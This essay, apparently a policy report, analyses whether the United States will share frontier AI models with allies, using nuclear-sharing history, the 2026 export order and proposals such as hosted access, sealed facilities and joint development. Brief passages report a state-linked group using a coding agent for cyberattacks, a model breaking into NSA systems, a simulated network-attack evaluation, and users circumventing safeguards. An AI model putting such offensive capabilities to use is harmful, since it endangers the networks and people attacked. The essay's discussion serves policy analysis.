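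Allies also made agreements with each other. Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership on 13 October, two days after the Telegraph's report. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) covers regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to test them, with Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. The two governments will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. They promised each other information about models but not access to them. AISI could quickly warn Canada about a serious danger it found in an American model, if its terms with the developer allowed this.

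In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers went further, agreeing to explore joint work on military AI and on secure computing facilities. AISI and its Norwegian counterpart will share what they know about testing. The statement creates no legal obligations, and neither country promised the other access to any model.

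The United States joined eight partners that month in a wider accord to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The accord seems to belong to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the supply chains behind AI. The accord's reported aims do not include guaranteed access to American models for the eight partners.

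## Would the same conditions lead states to share frontier AI?

The AI agreements that allies signed in the autumn of 2026 did not promise them American models, so a forecast has to rest on how the United States has treated allies before. The nuclear record suggests an argument by analogy:

- The United States gave close allies nuclear technology when certain conditions held.
- Those conditions hold for frontier AI, or allies could make them hold.
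- The United States will therefore share frontier AI with close allies.

The first step relies on eight American decisions, which are too few to show that any set of conditions guarantees sharing, so the conclusion can only be likely. The second step makes a separate claim about each of the seven conditions. Australia's reactor agreement shows that an ally need not meet them all, but in that case the United States kept the means of production. The record therefore suggests that an ally with no frontier developer would be allowed to use models but not be taught how to train them.

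### Threat, security and coercion

The United States and its allies face a common adversary that already uses AI against them. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to target about thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. An ally without the best models may find the flaws in its own networks after attackers do.

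Sputnik helped Britain because it suggested that the United States had fallen behind. In 2026 President Trump said "we are leading everybody by a lot", according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios report. A government that thinks it is ahead has less reason to pool its resources. Some of the danger also comes from the American models themselves. Senator Mark Warner said in June that the head of the NSA had told him Mythos broke into almost all of its classified systems within hours, according to The Economist's *Donald Trump's blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026). This ability is a reason to give allies the model so that they can repair their systems, but also to let fewer people use it.

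The closest allies have a good case that they could keep shared AI secure. Britain's AISI has tested unreleased models, and under AUKUS the United States certified that Australia's export controls were comparable to its own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that the case of Klaus Fuchs, who passed nuclear secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, still influences the discussion. But the supplier's security may be weaker than its allies'. RAND, an American research organisation, rates the protection of model weights from one to five, and only the top two levels protect against a determined state. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached level three.

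The United States does not expect to fight Britain or Australia, so Kroenig's main reason for withholding technology hardly applies. But Washington does use milder pressure. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026) reports that it made a technology agreement with Britain depend on progress in unrelated trade talks, which allowed it to suspend the agreement as a punishment. A supplier that values this kind of leverage will prefer to host a model for its allies rather than hand over the weights.

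### Few allies are near the frontier

Britain received weapon designs after it had built its own hydrogen bomb. To follow the same route, an ally would first have to train a frontier model, and none has. France and Canada come closest. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train and release general-purpose models, but both fall short of the frontier on estimated computing power, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). In 2024 the United States and China released 73 leading models and the rest of the world released 13, according to the count Merchant cites.

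An ally trying to match the best AI models would also face a standard that keeps rising, whereas the kind of bomb Britain had in 1952 was still a usable weapon in 1958. Woodward and Rogoyski put the growth in the cost of the most advanced models at two to three and a half times a year. At those rates, an ally that needed three years to match today's best model would find that the newest one cost between 8 and 43 times as much to train.

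The United States can also block this route more easily than it could in 1946, because allies would now need American-designed chips. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, asks in The Economist whether an administration that refused allies access to Fable would sell them enough chips to train a copy.

However, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) explains that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it tends to get cheaper as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. Some developers also publish their models' weights. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on a simulated attack against a company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. Leading American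 models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten.

An ally can download an open-weight model and run it without asking the US government. This revives the 1958 argument that there is little point in withholding what others already have. But that argument applies only to capabilities that have already spread, and allies most want those that haven't. Developers could also stop publishing the weights of their best models.

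### What allies could offer in return

The White House judges partners by how they can help the United States win the AI race, according to an Axios report reposted by Ya Libnan. What an ally offers in return therefore matters more than it did for the NATO hosts, whose airfields were valuable for their location. Merchant argues that an asset gives an ally leverage if the AI industry cannot do without it, cannot design around it and has few other sources for it.

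Testing skill meets those requirements only in part. AISI spends £66 million a year, far more than its Canadian and Australian counterparts, but ten governments now belong to the international network of such institutes, and private testing firms are growing too. Merchant thinks only classified testing is still scarce, because it requires the trust that exists within the Five Eyes. The events of 2026 fit her view, since AISI lost early access to new models in September despite its skill. A report in The Straits Times interpreted the October reversal as a softer American line on international safety work. British lobbying may have contributed as much to the reversal as British testing did.

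Minerals may be a better bargaining asset. China produces about 98 percent of the world's gallium, which chipmakers use, and processes about 90 percent of its rare earths. American companies would like another source. But Merchant finds that Australia's expected share of processing outside China is large enough to bargain with only for the rare earths neodymium and praseodymium. The same could become true of gallium if Australia built another refinery.

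Allies can also offer sites and electricity. Connecting a new data centre to the grid in Virginia can take four to seven years, while Australia has land, sunshine and a close alliance with the United States. But Australia faces plenty of competition as a place to run models. American cloud companies have disclosed commitments of about $36 billion in India, $18 billion in Japan and $16.5 billion in Australia. Merchant therefore wants Australia to host the training of frontier models, which requires much more trust. Canada could make a similar offer.

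The most valuable allied assets are probably in the chip industry. Belfield lists ASML in the Netherlands, which makes essential chipmaking machines; TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips; and suppliers in Japan and South Korea. Britain and Australia have nothing comparable. The value of European assets in general is harder to judge. According to *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni, 2026), it depends partly on whether profits go to general-purpose or specialised models.

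Leicht and Merchant disagree about whether this is enough. Leicht says in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (Axios, 2026) that no other country is close enough in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider. Merchant replies that a close ally gains influence by becoming indispensable, and that threatening to withhold its assets would destroy the trust that makes them valuable.

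Britain's uranium did not secure it any American weapon designs in 1948, and hosting a data centre might likewise fail to secure Australia access to frontier AI. Once an American company had built a data centre in Australia, it could keep using it to serve American customers even if Washington barred Australians from the newest model. Australia's bargaining position is therefore strongest before construction starts.

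### Companies own the models and sell them abroad

The American government ran the bomb programme, so nothing could reach an ally until officials acted. Companies sell AI and want foreign customers, so sharing goes ahead unless the government stops it. A British hospital, for example, can buy hosted access without a treaty or a vote in Congress. The need for government approval held up nuclear sharing for twelve years, but that condition is much easier to meet with AI.

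American AI companies also depend on foreign employees. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told The Economist that barring foreigners from a model amounts to stopping the company's research, so the June ban was "totally untenable" in the long run. This is a strong argument against a ban that covers staff. But the Commerce Department removed that problem on 26 June by exempting employees, which left allied governments no better off.

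Private ownership also means that either the developer or its government can refuse to share a model. A developer may raise its prices, serve bigger markets first when computing power is short, or keep its best model for selected customers. Australian organisations waited two months for Mythos Preview, according to the United States Studies Centre. The government can also overrule a developer that wants to sell. In July 2026, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that the administration had begun to decide which companies and agencies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approved private releases.

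A quarrel between Washington and a developer can also hurt uninvolved allies. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company wanted limits on how the military used its models. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that an objective observer could suspect personal animosity behind the June order, although his argument does not depend on this. Britain faced no equivalent risk in 1958, because the government that signed the treaty also supplied the technology.

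American officials understand the danger of relying on someone else's model. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, a government memo states that no vendor should be able to cut the United States off from a model it needs. But in June the government made Anthropic cut off US allies in this way.

### Was the June order another McMahon Act?

Two days after Commerce issued the order, The Economist compared it with the McMahon Act. In both cases, Britain had helped with the early work and then lost access when the technology proved powerful. The magazine added that nuclear cooperation resumed only after Britain had shown it could build a bomb, which is discouraging for allies that cannot train a frontier model.

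The comparison conveys the shock but exaggerates the legal change. The order lasted 18 days, while the Act and its successor kept weapon designs from Britain for almost twelve years. One official imposed and lifted the order by letter, whereas only Congress could change the Act. The order also named two products and let allies keep using Anthropic's older models, but the Act covered a whole field of knowledge.

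What came after the order may last longer. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) points out that Trump's executive order of 2 June expressly states that it creates no mandatory licensing. But the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, argues that the export controls turned this voluntary framework into licensing in all but name. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was unclear whether the framework stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

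Under an unpublished system, allies cannot prepare for the test they must pass. The McMahon Act was public, so Britain could read it, lobby Congress to amend it and, in 1958, pass the test that Congress wrote. The closer nuclear parallel may be the years after 1965, when presidents quietly stopped authorising new exchanges with Britain.

The Economist also compared AI with encryption. The United States restricted exports of public-key cryptography, which secures digital communications, from the 1970s to the 1990s, then largely gave up. The magazine thought nuclear technology was the better comparison because AI is more versatile than encryption and the American lead is clearer. If AI capabilities spread as quickly as Sytsma's framework suggests, the United States may still largely give up controls on any particular model, as it did with encryption.

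### How much does a supplier control?

Hosted access may not be easy to allow, although the nuclear pattern suggests it should be because the supplier stays in control. In the case of the June order, American officials worried about what users could do with the answers if they got around the safeguards. Just Security points out that this is a separate problem from theft of the model, because an adversary can get harmful answers without having the weights.

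Barring foreigners is a poor solution to this problem. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, told The Economist that hackers can buy American identities on the black market to get access. A narrower rule could restrict access by user and purpose instead of nationality, which would let an allied power company look for flaws in its own software.

Transferring the weights creates a different difficulty, because theft is harder to detect. Removing a kilogram of uranium from a store leaves a gap in the accounts, but copying a weights file leaves the original unchanged, so the supplier may learn of the theft only when the copy turns up elsewhere. Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel. Guards, isolated machines and limits on how much data can leave a building make copying harder, but no inspection could later prove that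 it had not happened. The main limit on the supplier's loss is that a stolen model becomes less valuable as newer ones appear.

### One model, three ways to share it with Australia

Suppose Australia's signals intelligence agency wants to use an American frontier model to find flaws in the software that runs the Australian power grid. The United States could share the model in three ways.

| | Hosted access | Weights in a sealed facility | Weights and training methods |
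|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest nuclear counterpart | American bombs at Kleine Brogel | A welded power unit | Weapon designs under the 1958 agreement |
| Who runs the model | An American company, usually abroad | An American company, in Australia | Australia |
| What Australia can change | Its own instructions | What the supplier permits | Anything, including the safeguards |
| After an American cutoff | Access ends within hours | Updates end, and the service may too | Australia keeps an ageing model |
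| Could Australia train the next model? | No | No | Only with enough chips and specialists |

With hosted access, the agency would send code to the company's computers and get back a list of flaws. The model would stay under American control, like the bombs in Belgium. Belgium doesn't use the bombs day to day, but the agency would lose a working tool if the supplier withdrew the model. Australia would still have the lists it had already received.

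A sealed facility would suit secret code that the agency did not want to send abroad. Australia is already preparing something similar, a A$2 billion computing platform for top secret work that Amazon is due to start running in 2027. The company could install the weights there, and Australians could use the model without being able to open or copy it, much as a submarine crew uses a sealed reactor.

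The reactor comparison fails in two ways. First, a submarine's reactor lasts as long as the submarine, but model weights become outdated with each new release. Merchant calls them a "depreciating asset" because every new version needs another transfer. Second, an Australian crew runs the reactor, but Amazon's staff would run the facility. If the United States ordered the staff to stop, Australia could order them to continue, but Merchant sees no guarantee that Australia would prevail. Australia could seize the building, but if the company had encrypted the weights, they would be unusable without the key, like a bomb without its code.

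With the weights and the training methods, Australia could adapt the model to its own data, remove the safeguards and keep using it whatever Washington decided. This would resemble the 1958 Mutual Defense Agreement, which gave Britain weapon designs but no finished weapons, except that Australia would also get a working model. Australia would still be less able than Britain was to build a successor. Britain had the laboratories and factories to use the American designs, but Australia would need a vast number of American-designed chips, and the methods might be out of date before it had them.

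Based on the nuclear record, hosted access is the most likely of the three for Australia. A sealed facility is plausible for intelligence agencies that already share secrets with Washington. Sharing training methods would go further than anything the United States has done for an ally without a comparable programme of its own.

### Proposals for allied access

Merchant thinks Australia cannot become self-sufficient and should bargain over the terms of its dependence. Her "managed dependence" has two aims. Australia should get the same models as US users, without restrictions, and American companies should reliably provide the computing power it needs at home for sensitive work. The Australian government would seek promises from the US government, AI developers and data centre companies, so that breaking one would not end the others. It has already signed a memorandum with Anthropic on safety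 research and economic data. Britain has stronger memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which commit the companies to providing AI inside government.

She also wants Washington to exempt Australia from export controls on frontier models, as it did for most defence trade under AUKUS. An exemption would help with future orders, but it might not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because Anthropic could not tell at short notice which users were Australian. It would not cover informal requests, such as the one that limited GPT-5.6. Her first aim goes beyond what any nuclear ally has obtained.

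The United States Studies Centre suggests a more modest arrangement with tiers of access. Security agencies and vetted organisations in allied countries could use the most powerful models for defensive work, while the public used weaker ones. OpenAI already does something like this with its GPT-5.5-Cyber model. Tiers would address the fear of misuse better than a ban on all foreigners, but US officials would still have to decide who belonged in each tier.

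Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would review the security risks of frontier models and impose proportionate remedies. The agency would work towards mutual recognition of reviews with allied governments. Critics expect the industry or the White House to capture such an agency. Rasser answers that the June episode, in which officials acted on one company's unverified claims about another, was already a form of capture. His plan would give allies the published procedure they now lack, but it needs an act of Congress.

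*Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs* (Sofi, 2026) proposes that the United States share computers with its allies rather than models. Trump's Genesis Mission gives American companies access to federal supercomputers, and all 24 organisations in the first round of agreements were American. Sofi would offer similar agreements to Britain and Australia, so that Australia could train a model on its own submarine sonar data and keep control of the result. This would help allies learn to train models, which hosted access to models does not. Sofi concedes that current American priorities may make the proposal impossible, and that Australians might not trust American machines with their data.

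Belfield's plan is the most ambitious. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would build frontier models together, in a partnership like the F-35 programme, with tiers based on what each country pays. Allies would contribute money, chips, energy and talent. The United States would host the computers and make most of the decisions. Partners could use the finished model over a network, or licensed bodies in each country could hold the weights under inspection. He compares the second option to an enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations.

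He ranks such a partnership as more legitimate and safer than a private or purely American project, but the least feasible of the three. The F-35 is also a discouraging precedent, because partners never received its source code and Turkey was removed from the program. Allies joining an AI partnership would want written rights to the model weights and updates before paying.

Belfield thinks that if the United States refused, allies could build a frontier model without it, using Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He considers this second best, partly because the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China. The plan may be mainly useful as a bargaining threat.

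Woodward and Rogoyski propose a middle course between independence and reliance. Most states cannot train models at the leaders' pace, but they can control where models run, what data they use and how they are deployed. They could also pool resources regionally, negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a backup. Merchant objects to spending heavily on a national model because importing is cheaper while American access is open, and a lagging model would be too far behind to replace the American one if access closed. The Kimi K3 results suggest that she underestimates how useful a lagging model would be in a cutoff. A model that gets halfway through a simulated attack is a poor substitute for one that usually finishes it, but it could still find many of the flaws in a power company's network.

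### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Researchers have often looked to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that do so and sorted them into four areas: the early control of new technologies, international security, international agreements, and domestic safety rules. Sharing between allies is not a separate area, although some works propose sharing AI's benefits with states that accept controls.

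She concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It provides concepts such as deterrence, helps identify policies that are likely to fail and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. But the argument that the United States will share AI because it shared reactors is a prediction, and it holds only if the two cases are alike in whatever caused the sharing.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in three ways. AI has far more uses, it has no scarce input like enriched uranium that a few states can control, and its value rises gradually with performance, whereas even an old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position. They are arguing against the idea of an international agency to stop the spread of AI, but the same differences affect sharing between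 allies.

AI's range of uses makes sharing more likely than the nuclear record suggests. American companies sell AI to foreign banks and hospitals, so a ban would lose them revenue and customers' trust, while the McMahon Act cost American exporters very little. The lack of a scarce input also weakens the case for withholding AI, because allies may find substitutes. Horowitz and Kahn cite the smuggling of advanced chips to China as evidence that even hardware controls leak. But they wrote a year before the June order, which showed that a government can quickly cut off access to a hosted model even if it cannot contain the knowledge behind it.

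Because AI's value grows gradually, Washington can give allies an older model and keep the newest for itself, whereas with France's bombs it had to decide whether to help at all. Australia's two-month wait for Mythos Preview and the White House's wish to test models before AISI both fit this pattern of delay. A few months may matter little to a hospital, but they could matter a great deal if, as some researchers expect, models learn to improve themselves and the first country to have one gains a lasting lead. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might have such an effect, though they call it an unproven concept. In that case, allies would most need the last model before the breakthrough, and Washington would be least willing to share it.
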